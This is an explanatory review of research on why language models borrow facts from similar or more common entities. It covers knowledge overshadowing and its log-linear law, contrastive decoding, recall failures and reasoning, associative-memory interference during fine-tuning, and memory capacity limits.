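Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the term for prompts that contain more than one condition. Condition A overshadows condition B if

*P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A)*

The model answers much as it would if B were missing. For example, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B gave a list that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are AI scientists but not women.

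In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues defined overshadowing more exactly by comparing two sets of true statements. The prompts in the two sets share most of their words and differ in a few. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Day". When the training text contains many statements with the first answer and few with the second, overshadowing occurs if the model gives the common answer to the rarer prompt, as in "Happy Groundhog Year".

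They measure it with a relative hallucination rate:

*R = HR ÷ RR*

HR is how often the rarer prompts get the common answer, and RR is how often the common prompts get it. R is HR divided by RR, so if HR is 30% and RR is 60%, R is 50%. Dividing by RR corrects for how well the model has learned the common pattern, since it can't misapply a pattern it hasn't learned. R also excludes other wrong answers, so it comes closer to counting borrowed facts than an ordinary error rate does.

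### The log-linear law

According to Zhang and colleagues, R depends on three quantities:

- *P*, relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones.
- *L*, relative length, is the number of tokens in the whole rarer prompt divided by the number that distinguish it.
- *S* is the size of the model, measured by its number of weights.

The paper's example for *L* is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". Only "singer" distinguishes this prompt from similar ones about politicians. The other six words are shared, so if each word is one token, *L* = (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. Changing "singer" to "opera singer" would give two distinguishing words and *L* = (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, so the law predicts less overshadowing.

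The law for popularity is

*R = α log(P ÷ P₀)*

where *α* and *P₀* are constants fitted to the data. The laws for length and size have the same form, with their own constants. Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same number of percentage points to R. If R were 40% at a ratio of 10:1 and 60% at 100:1, the law would predict 46% at 20:1 and 80% at 1,000:1. At 100,000:1 it would predict 120%, meaning that the rarer prompts get the common answer more often than the common prompts do. The line must flatten somewhere before that.

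To test the law, the researchers trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, so that they could control exactly how often each pattern appeared. They used popularity ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, relative lengths of up to 100, and models with 160 million to 13 billion weights. They changed one quantity at a time, and in each case R rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The training data contained no false statements, which is good evidence that an imbalance between true statements can cause errors on its own.

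They then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary English, with tasks about times, places, gender, negation, logic and arithmetic. The lines fitted to the random-token data predicted the new rates with a mean relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 46% when the actual rate was 50%.

This is surprisingly accurate for such different data, but the test was small. Each task had only ten rarer statements at each popularity ratio, so the observed rates are rough, even averaged over five runs. The law also consists of three separate lines, and doesn't predict what happens when popularity and length change together.

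Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralization. A model learns a pattern from many examples and extends it to cases where it doesn't hold. In the 2024 paper, stronger weight decay, a standard technique for helping models generalize, also raised the hallucination rate. Both papers derive a bound on the model's error, which has roughly this form:

*error on new common statements ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2m)*

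Here *m* is the number of common statements, *C* measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The factor *μ* shrinks as the shared part of the prompt gets longer. A larger number of common statements and a longer shared text therefore both lower the bound, which matches the direction of the law. But the bound covers only the common statements, so it doesn't prove that a model that handles them better must get the rarer ones wrong.

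### From random tokens to real entities

These experiments are very different from asking a model about a little-known chemist. One sample from the fine-tuning data has five statements about invented events set in Dubai and one about an invented event set in Istanbul. Nothing in the descriptions points to the right city, and one of the Dubai events is a man accepting a job and moving to Paris. A model that ignores the descriptions and always answers "Dubai" is right five times out of six.

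Zhang and colleagues describe this default route in much the same way, writing that the whole event description is overshadowed. The Kaplan error differs because part of the paper's title points to a particular neighbor, so a law fitted to one kind of error may not apply to the other.

For a real entity, it is also unclear which statements to count as the common ones. If a model gives our chemist the wrong university, they could be all statements about where chemists work, those about one similar chemist, or those containing the words "professor at". Each choice gives a different *P*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure popularity precisely in natural text.

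Unusual names tend to break into more tokens, which lowers the relative length *L*, so the length law by itself predicts less overshadowing for them. Their rarity could easily outweigh this, but we can't calculate by how much without a formula that combines the two effects.

The closest thing to a test on real entities is the 2024 paper's comparison of OLMo's answers with counts from its training text. For the question about female AI scientists, the researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The count probably missed some relevant text, because OLMo also named Fei-Fei Li, a woman. If there had been no mentions of women, there would have been no rarer fact to suppress. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein, although statements without "not" were only about 1.6 times as common as statements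 with it. OLMo's answers followed the more common pattern in both cases, but the counts are too crude to test the law.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of a prompt for GPT-4o. When they asked about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat would be alive. When they listed the box's contents at greater length, still including a dead cat, it answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment with a living cat. This fits the law, but the longer prompt is also closer to the usual description of the experiment, so length may not be the cause.

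### Whether larger models overshadow more

Both papers conclude that larger models overshadow more. The 2024 results for Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, give only weak support. The table shows relative hallucination rates on random-token data, in percent:

| Model size | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
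| 410 million | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |

The effect of popularity is clear in every row. The effect of size is small and uneven, and at 100:1 the smallest model has a higher rate than the largest. In the fine-tuning test on locations, GPT-J had the lowest rate of five models at 10:1 (28.8%) and the highest at 100:1 (76.0%). Those five models came from different families, so they differed in more than size.

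Whether larger models overshadow more may depend on when researchers stop training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on similar random-token data and measured overshadowing after every pass through it. The rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training, then eventually fell to zero. Larger models began to overshadow earlier but recovered faster, so a larger model could look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later.

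Their explanation is that training first reduces the largest sources of error, which are mostly the common statements. Once the model has learned these, the rarer statements make up more of the remaining error, so further training improves the model's predictions on them. As the models recovered, they developed attention heads that focused on the distinguishing token. In one model, such a head in layer 5 passed information to that layer's MLP, and the right answer then overtook the common one.

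These models saw the same small dataset many times, so they had repeated chances to learn each rarer statement. Models pretrained on web text get far fewer chances, and Huang and colleagues found that recovery took longer with larger datasets. They suggest that large pretrained models still overshadow rare facts because training hasn't corrected those errors enough. This is plausible, but they tested it only on small models. The evidence that larger models overshadow more facts is weak, and we can infer little from it about today's largest models.

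### Correcting the answer by contrast

If a common pattern is suppressing the right answer, removing the pattern's influence should bring that answer out. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method, Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge (CoDA), tries to do this without further training:

1. Run the model on the full prompt. Keep only the possible next tokens whose probability is at least 1% of the most likely token's.
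2. Mask one token in the prompt and run the model again. If the probabilities barely change, the masked token may be overshadowed. Tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt count as evidence against this. Repeat with other tokens until the method finds an overshadowed one.
3. Score each remaining answer by how much the masked token raises its probability, and choose the highest:

*score = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | masked prompt)*

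If an answer is plausible only with the full prompt, it has no usable second term, so the method substitutes a low value from the other answers.

For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. Suppose his name has a probability of 50% with the full prompt and 60% without "African", while an African researcher's name has 10% and 2%. The score is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, which is −0.18 for Bengio and 1.61 for the African researcher, so the method chooses the latter. The 1% threshold excludes absurd answers that happen to have a high ratio.

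CoDA clearly improved accuracy on the tests for which Zhang and colleagues designed it. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Test | Llama-2 7B | With CoDA | Mistral 7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Passages with a swapped answer | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
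| Random-token sentences | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

None of these tests is about obscure real entities. In the first, the model must end a familiar proverb with a different last word, as in "Actions speak louder than thoughts". The second changes the answer in a passage and checks whether the model follows the passage instead of its memory. On TriviaQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, CoDA raised Llama-2's accuracy only from 56.0% to 56.3%. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger current models.

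The method also helps less when overshadowing is stronger. The 2024 version reduced Llama-2's hallucination rate on random-token data by 31.6% at a ratio of 10:1 but by only 14.0% at 100:1. If an obscure person's name has no effect on the probabilities, masking it changes nothing, so every answer scores zero and there is no difference to amplify. Contrastive decoding can therefore help only when the model has some information about the target.

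### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Overshadowing requires the model to have stored the suppressed fact. The best evidence on how often this is true comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They generated eight answers to each question and counted a question as passed if more than half of the answers they could grade were right.

The storage test gave the model the passage leading up to the fact, and had two versions, a text to complete and a question. The model only had to pass one, but it had to do so without reasoning, so that it couldn't work out the answer from other facts. The recall test required it to answer all four questions correctly. Two were direct, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

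GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet the leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% even with it. Over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were recall failures, and the proportion was higher for stronger models. So for facts on Wikipedia, the main condition for overshadowing is usually met.

The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how the two are defined. A model needs only one success to count as having stored a fact, but four to count as recalling it. If it passed each of the four questions 92% of the time, independently, it would still fail to recall 28% of the facts. The questions are not independent in practice, but 26% to 34% is clearly not the share of individual questions that the models got wrong.

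Recall depends on the direction of the question as well as the entity's popularity. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But the models could often recognize an answer that they failed to produce. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

Overshadowing would predict this, because a multiple-choice question removes most of the competing answers. But it also puts the right answer in the prompt, which could help the model recall a weak link even if nothing was suppressing it. Calderon and colleagues report how often recall failed but don't analyze which wrong answers the models gave. To show that overshadowing caused the failures, researchers would have to check whether the wrong answers came from a more common pattern, and whether weakening that pattern brought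 back the right one.

Results for Google's Gemma 3 models also suggest how larger models could overshadow more facts while making fewer errors overall. The share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% in the version with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common, peaking at 40% of facts without reasoning and 33% with it. Only stored facts can be overshadowed, so a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

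### How reasoning recovers a fact

Reasoning models produce intermediate text before they answer. In the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, this reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those it hadn't stored. It also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. These gains are surprising because the questions don't require deduction.

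In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They generated 100 answers to each question to see whether the right one ever appeared. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it, so asking repeatedly without reasoning was a poor substitute.

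Some of the benefit came from the extra computation, whatever the text contained. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length:

| | No reasoning | Filler text | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

These figures are average accuracy for a single answer. By this measure, filler accounted for more than three quarters of the gain. A single "Let me think." helped less, so length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

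The content of the reasoning helped too, especially over many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts the model had listed while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement that reasoning gave across repeated attempts, and clearly more than filler of similar length did. They call the effect factual priming and compare it to how thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones.

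One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With filler text, it named the seventh king, Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, which looks like a fact taken from a nearby king. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. The list may have worked by strengthening the right answer, by ruling out the nearby kings, or both.

A model can also recall false facts while reasoning. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the texts with only correct facts and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

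Part of this gap must come from hard questions, which lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To account for that, Gekhman and colleagues compared texts about the same question. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line, whose slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy. However, noise in the accuracy without false facts would also flatten the line, and some of these accuracies come from as few as ten texts. False facts probably do some harm, but the large gaps in the overall figures exaggerate it.

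Keeping only the reasoning texts whose facts passed the check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So choosing better reasoning can help, but a system with web search could often just look up the answer.

Reasoning models also don't necessarily retrieve stored facts well by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling such models to think step by step could improve their recall, although the models don't need this instruction for mathematics or programming.

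### Where two stored answers compete

In overshadowing, answers compete. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where in the network such competition happens. They trained four models, including GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, the training data included two biographies that disagreed about the person's university or employer. They also trained a second copy of each model on data without the contradictions.

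They converted the hidden states at each layer into predictions and measured how uncertain these were. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became more certain through the middle layers. At layer 40 of 48, the copy with contradictory facts started to become less certain as its probabilities shifted toward competing answers, while the other copy kept becoming more certain. The other three models showed a similar pattern. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that attention extracts the answer in the upper layers.

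To test whether attention heads there determine which answer the model gives, Pham and colleagues found the 30 heads that most supported the losing answer and multiplied their output by five. This made the model give that answer instead in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. They also ran the test on real entities, after training the models on texts that contained both a fact and a false alternative. The answer switched in only 48% to 78% of those cases, which is another reason to be cautious about applying results from invented data to real entities.

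The researchers found no common group of heads that settles such conflicts. They suggest that separate groups retrieve the two answers, and that the model gives the one with the stronger signal. That fits the additive account, but the groups overlap heavily. Of the 30 heads that most supported each answer, on average only about 5 to 14 did not also support the other, with fewer for real entities than for invented ones. Many of the shared heads may be relation heads, which raise the scores of universities in general.

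The study left out the MLPs, although they probably store much of the knowledge. It also examined models that had learned two contradictory statements about the same person, whereas in overshadowing a true statement about one thing suppresses a fact about another.

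## How similar entities interfere in the weights

Overshadowing links a borrowed fact to how often patterns appear in the training text. The neighbor route also needs a mechanism inside the model that retrieves a fact stored about one entity when the prompt names another. The main candidate is associative memory, in which many facts share the same weights and similar entities have similar keys.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) traces this idea from Hebb's learning rule of 1949, through the Hopfield networks of the 1980s, to the view of a transformer's MLPs as key-value memories. Some evidence for it comes from real language models. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that they could easily change which fact an open model retrieved by changing the context, even when the context's factual meaning stayed the same. They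 suggest that some tokens act as retrieval cues, as they would in an associative memory.

### A worked example

In the simplest version, each subject has a key *k*, each answer has a vector *u*, and both are lists of *d* numbers. Storing a fact adds the product of its answer and its key to a *d* × *d* table of weights:

*W = Σ s u kᵀ*

Here *s* is the strength of the fact. To look up a subject with key *q*, the model multiplies *W* by *q*:

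*Wq = Σ s (k · q) u*

The result contains every stored answer, weighted by its strength and by the key overlap *k · q*. If all keys have length 1, the overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose *W* stores a famous entity with strength 10 and an obscure one with strength 3. Their keys overlap by 0.6, and their answers are perpendicular, so neither answer adds to the other's score.

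| Lookup | Score of the famous entity's answer | Score of the obscure entity's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Famous entity | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Obscure entity | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Looking up the obscure entity returns the famous entity's answer. If the two entities' answers were the only candidates, softmax would give the wrong one a probability of 95%, so the model would also be confident.

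The obscure entity borrows the famous one's answer whenever 10 × overlap is greater than 3, so whenever the overlap is above 3/10. The famous entity would borrow the obscure one's answer only if 3 × overlap were greater than 10, which is impossible because the overlap can't be more than 1. So only the obscure entity can borrow in this example. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such strengths and overlaps for a borrowed fact in a real language model.

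Neighbors that aren't famous can also outweigh the correct answer if there are enough of them. If five neighbors of strength 3 each overlap with the target by 0.3 and all share the same answer, that answer gets a score of 5 × 3 × 0.3 = 4.5, which is higher than the correct answer's 3. This could be how a model guesses someone's nationality from the form of their name.

A real model can do better than this simple sum. With only two facts, other weights can return both answers exactly, as long as the two keys point in different directions. Training pushes the model toward such weights each time it gets the obscure entity wrong, but this correction has few chances to happen because few texts mention that entity.

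MLPs can also reduce the leakage because they are nonlinear. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) construct an MLP memory that raises each overlap to a power. With a power of 3, an overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.216, so the famous answer scores only 2.16 and the true one scores higher. The model would now borrow the famous answer only if the overlap were above 0.67. How often the neighbor route produces errors therefore depends on both how similar the keys are and how sharply real MLPs separate them.

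### Invented cities that damage facts about real ones

The best test of leakage in real language models comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, mostly the version with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. They then tested it on other questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these first rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

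Three explanations were plausible: the model might have learned to answer even when it didn't know the fact, it might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training procedure were the same for both.

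The model learned all the invented facts at every scale, from a thousand to a million. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million places with name-like labels, but by only 0 to 4 points at any scale when the places had random identifiers. Limited capacity, or a habit of answering even when it doesn't know, should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. When invented names or random labels replaced the real country names, the loss at a million facts was still 38 to 41 points for places with name-like labels and about 4 for those with identifiers.

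Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's hidden states for each kind were to those for real cities. They then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Type of name | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
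| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. This is good evidence that overlap matters, although the names also differ in how recognizable their format is. A model could learn to treat names beginning with "Loc_" separately, which would protect the real places for a reason other than low initial overlap.

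The experiment shows that facts can leak between entities through overlap, but it doesn't show obscure entities picking up the facts of famous ones. Training on new facts about places that appear in no other text corrupted facts about real places that the model had learned well. In the worked example, facts leak from the famous entity to the obscure one. Fine-tuning can reverse that direction because it trains the model intensively on the new facts and leaves out most of the old ones.

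The losses also don't show whose country the model gave instead. Kaplan and colleagues use the example of a model placing Milan in Greece after learning that Bergadena is there. But they spread the countries about evenly over the invented places, so the ones most similar to Milan would have been in many different countries. A direct test of borrowing would be to take obscure real entities that a model gets wrong and check whether its answers match facts about the entities most similar to them more often than facts about less similar but equally famous ones. The next step would be to reduce the overlap inside the model and see whether the borrowed answers disappeared.

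One result suggests that weaker facts are more vulnerable. In the experiment with 8,000 new facts, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 13 points on facts the model had known reliably, and by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on facts it had recalled only under some prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points on the reliably known facts and 18 to 19 points on the others.

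### Why overlap would predict forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with the same kind of memory as in the worked example. One training step on a new fact changes the weights by

*ΔW = η (u_new − ū) k_newᵀ*

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. As the model learns the fact, *ū* approaches *u_new* and the updates shrink. A fact's strength therefore need not grow in proportion to how often the training text repeats it.

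When the model next looks up Milan, the score of any answer *y* has changed by

*η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × [k_new · k_Milan]*

The first bracket depends only on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two keys. If the overlap is zero, learning about Bergadena can't affect Milan's scores. If it is large, Milan's score for Greece rises along with Bergadena's.

After *M* new facts, many small changes have added up. Some raise an answer's score and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and their typical size depends on the square root of

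*S = M × average squared overlap*

The model forgets Milan's country when the changes exceed its margin *m*, the lead that Italy had over the next answer. Roughly,

*P(forget) ≈ g(m ÷ (η √(S/d)))*

where *g* is a decreasing function. Doubling every overlap thus does as much damage as quadrupling the number of new facts. Facts with a small margin are the easiest to lose, which fits the larger losses for partly known ones.

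The experiments break some of the derivation's assumptions. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but thousands of the invented places share each country. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but they moved. In a middle layer, hidden states for real places drifted by about 5% in every condition as the model learned the question format. With name-like places, the drift continued to about 11%, so some of the damage may come from changes to the keys rather than leakage between fixed ones.

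The formula also gives the wrong order if we insert the measured similarities. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, *S* is at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000, even if every overlap were 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Hidden states for unrelated texts may share a large common component that raises their similarity without causing confusion. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict orderings, and it gets the order right when either the number of facts or the type of name stays the same.

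### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The remedy that worked best was self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself:

1. Fine-tune the model once through the questions it can already answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Keep a frozen copy of this model as the teacher.
3. Train on the known and new facts together, with a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's:

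*loss = prediction error + λ × difference from the teacher's probabilities*

Here *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The table compares self-distillation with other ways of limiting change, each at its best setting, in the experiment with 8,000 new facts:

| Method | Accuracy on old facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
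| Penalty for moving from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC (protects the weights judged most important) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

With self-distillation, the loss from the peak fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Limiting how far the weights move can't work as well, because it restricts all changes equally, whether or not they leak into similar facts. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, matching the teacher on only its 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as matching it on all of them, with a loss of about 3 points. Matching it on 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10, as in standard fine-tuning. Self-distillation therefore works by preserving the balance between the plausible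 answers, where a neighbor's answer would compete with the true one.

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This is enough if the aim is only to teach the model a format. But in the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention weight. Self-distillation needed no such change and kept accuracy on old facts at about 95% in these models, compared with 85% to 86% for standard fine-tuning.

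Both remedies also helped with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers:

| Training on Alpaca | Loss of factual accuracy from the peak (points) | Answers preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 7.4 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 0.9 | 47.2% |

The factual test had only 229 questions and the preference test 200, so differences of a point or two mean little. These remedies also preserve the model's existing answers, so if it gave an obscure composer a similar composer's birthplace before fine-tuning, self-distillation would tend to preserve that error.

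### How many facts fit

If all keys had to be perpendicular, a table of *d* × *d* weights could hold only *d* facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that random keys, which overlap slightly, let the number of facts grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, both in such a table and in an MLP. Using the weights efficiently therefore requires some overlap between keys.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for a linear memory with random keys and answers. For every one of *n* facts to have its true answer ranked first, the memory needs

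*d² > 2n ln n*

Suitable weights almost certainly exist above this threshold and almost certainly don't exist below it. The proof concerns very large memories, but a rough calculation explains the formula. The true answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer gets a small random score from all the overlaps, with a typical size of √*n* ÷ *d*. The largest of *n* such scores is about √(2 ln *n*) times the typical size, and the threshold is where that largest score reaches 1.

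With *d* = 1,000, the limit is about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for perpendicular keys. At that limit, a typical wrong answer scores about 0.21, but the highest-scoring of the 46,000 is close to 1. Past the limit, a simple sum still holds information about the facts. By the same rough calculation, with 100,000 facts the true answer would typically rank around 80th out of 100,000, and a later layer could still pick it out using other information.

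These results alone don't explain borrowed facts. When the keys are random and every fact is equally strong, chance determines which wrong answer the memory returns, and it could belong to anything stored there. For an obscure entity to get the answer of a particular famous one, the keys must reflect real similarities between entities or the facts must differ in strength. Both conditions hold in the worked example.

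The research on capacity used proofs and small artificial tasks, not real language models. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used the same methods in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* to study how a one-layer transformer learns such a memory. With shorter keys, a model can store more facts per weight, but the keys overlap more, so it may need more training examples to learn the facts, especially when the relevant token is hidden in a long text. This could make rare facts harder to learn, since they appear in few examples, but the study didn't test that because all its facts were equally common.

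Associative memories can also produce default answers. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model passes through a training stage they call "hallucination," in which it gives each answer the probability that answer has for the relation in the training data, regardless of the subject.

### Facts stored in the entity's own representation

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training builds the facts about an entity into the entity's own vector. In an associative memory, by contrast, the key only identifies the entity, and the weights link it to those facts. In the paper's account, a person's vector is a sum of parts for birthplace, occupation, language and so on, and a small MLP selects the part that matches the relation.

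Researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations each, assigning the answers at random. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough to memorize everything when the model could learn the subjects' vectors, but 16 relations required 512 numbers per vector when these stayed at random starting values, as in the associative-memory theory. The researchers then froze the trained MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded new facts. The MLP could extract many of these facts, so it had learned how to select an answer rather than only storing particular facts.

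The two accounts predict different errors. Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short for all the facts and classified the wrong answers, here for models with 16 relations:

| Vectors | Accuracy | Errors giving the same subject's answer to another relation | Errors giving one of the ten nearest subjects' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 32 numbers | 13% | 81% | 3.0% |
| Learned, 48 numbers | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
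| Random, 256 numbers | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Chance | | 0.37% | 0.24% |

In most errors, the model gave a different fact about the same entity, and in only about 3% it gave a similar entity's fact. When a model with 48 numbers per vector was wrong, the true answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. These results suggest that a model can confuse an entity's own facts far more often than it confuses the entity with a similar one.

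That balance may not hold for real entities. In the experiment, all the relations shared one pool of answers, so nothing marked an answer as the wrong type. A language model is unlikely to give "physicist" as a birthplace, although it could easily confuse two cities linked to the same person. The facts were also random and equally common, so there were no famous subjects and no natural groups of similar subjects. The experiment therefore probably overstates the wrong-relation route and understates the neighbor route.

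Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this structure in five real language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. They trained linear probes to predict an answer's output vector from the hidden state at the subject's last token. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, probes for three of the models ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers. Successful probes don't show that the models themselves retrieve the answers by the proposed mechanism. The researchers left the connection between their error types and real hallucinations for future work.

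Both accounts could be partly right. In the steps that Geva and colleagues described, the early MLPs could act as an associative memory that mixes in facts from similar entities, and the later attention heads could then sometimes select the wrong relation. Neighbor errors and wrong-relation errors would then arise at different stages of the same recall process.

### Spurious memories

Some associative memories can also return a pattern that was never stored. In a Hopfield network, each stored pattern is a low point in an energy landscape, and recall moves downhill from a partial or noisy pattern until it reaches a low point. Ideally, that is the right memory, but some low points match no stored pattern. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports that the number of these spurious states grows exponentially with the number of stored patterns. Some spurious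 states are mixtures of several stored patterns, and *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) constructs such mixtures explicitly for both classical and newer versions of the network.

The comparison with hallucination predates language models. In 1987, the psychiatric researcher Ralph Hoffman stored more and more patterns in a Hopfield network and compared the resulting "parasitic" states to the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia. *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019) points out that his theory rested only on a similarity in behavior, without biological evidence.

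*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to language models. Dense associative memories are newer relatives of the Hopfield network that can hold far more patterns. In the paper's version, new low points appear at the average of nearby patterns, while the original patterns can still be retrieved perfectly.

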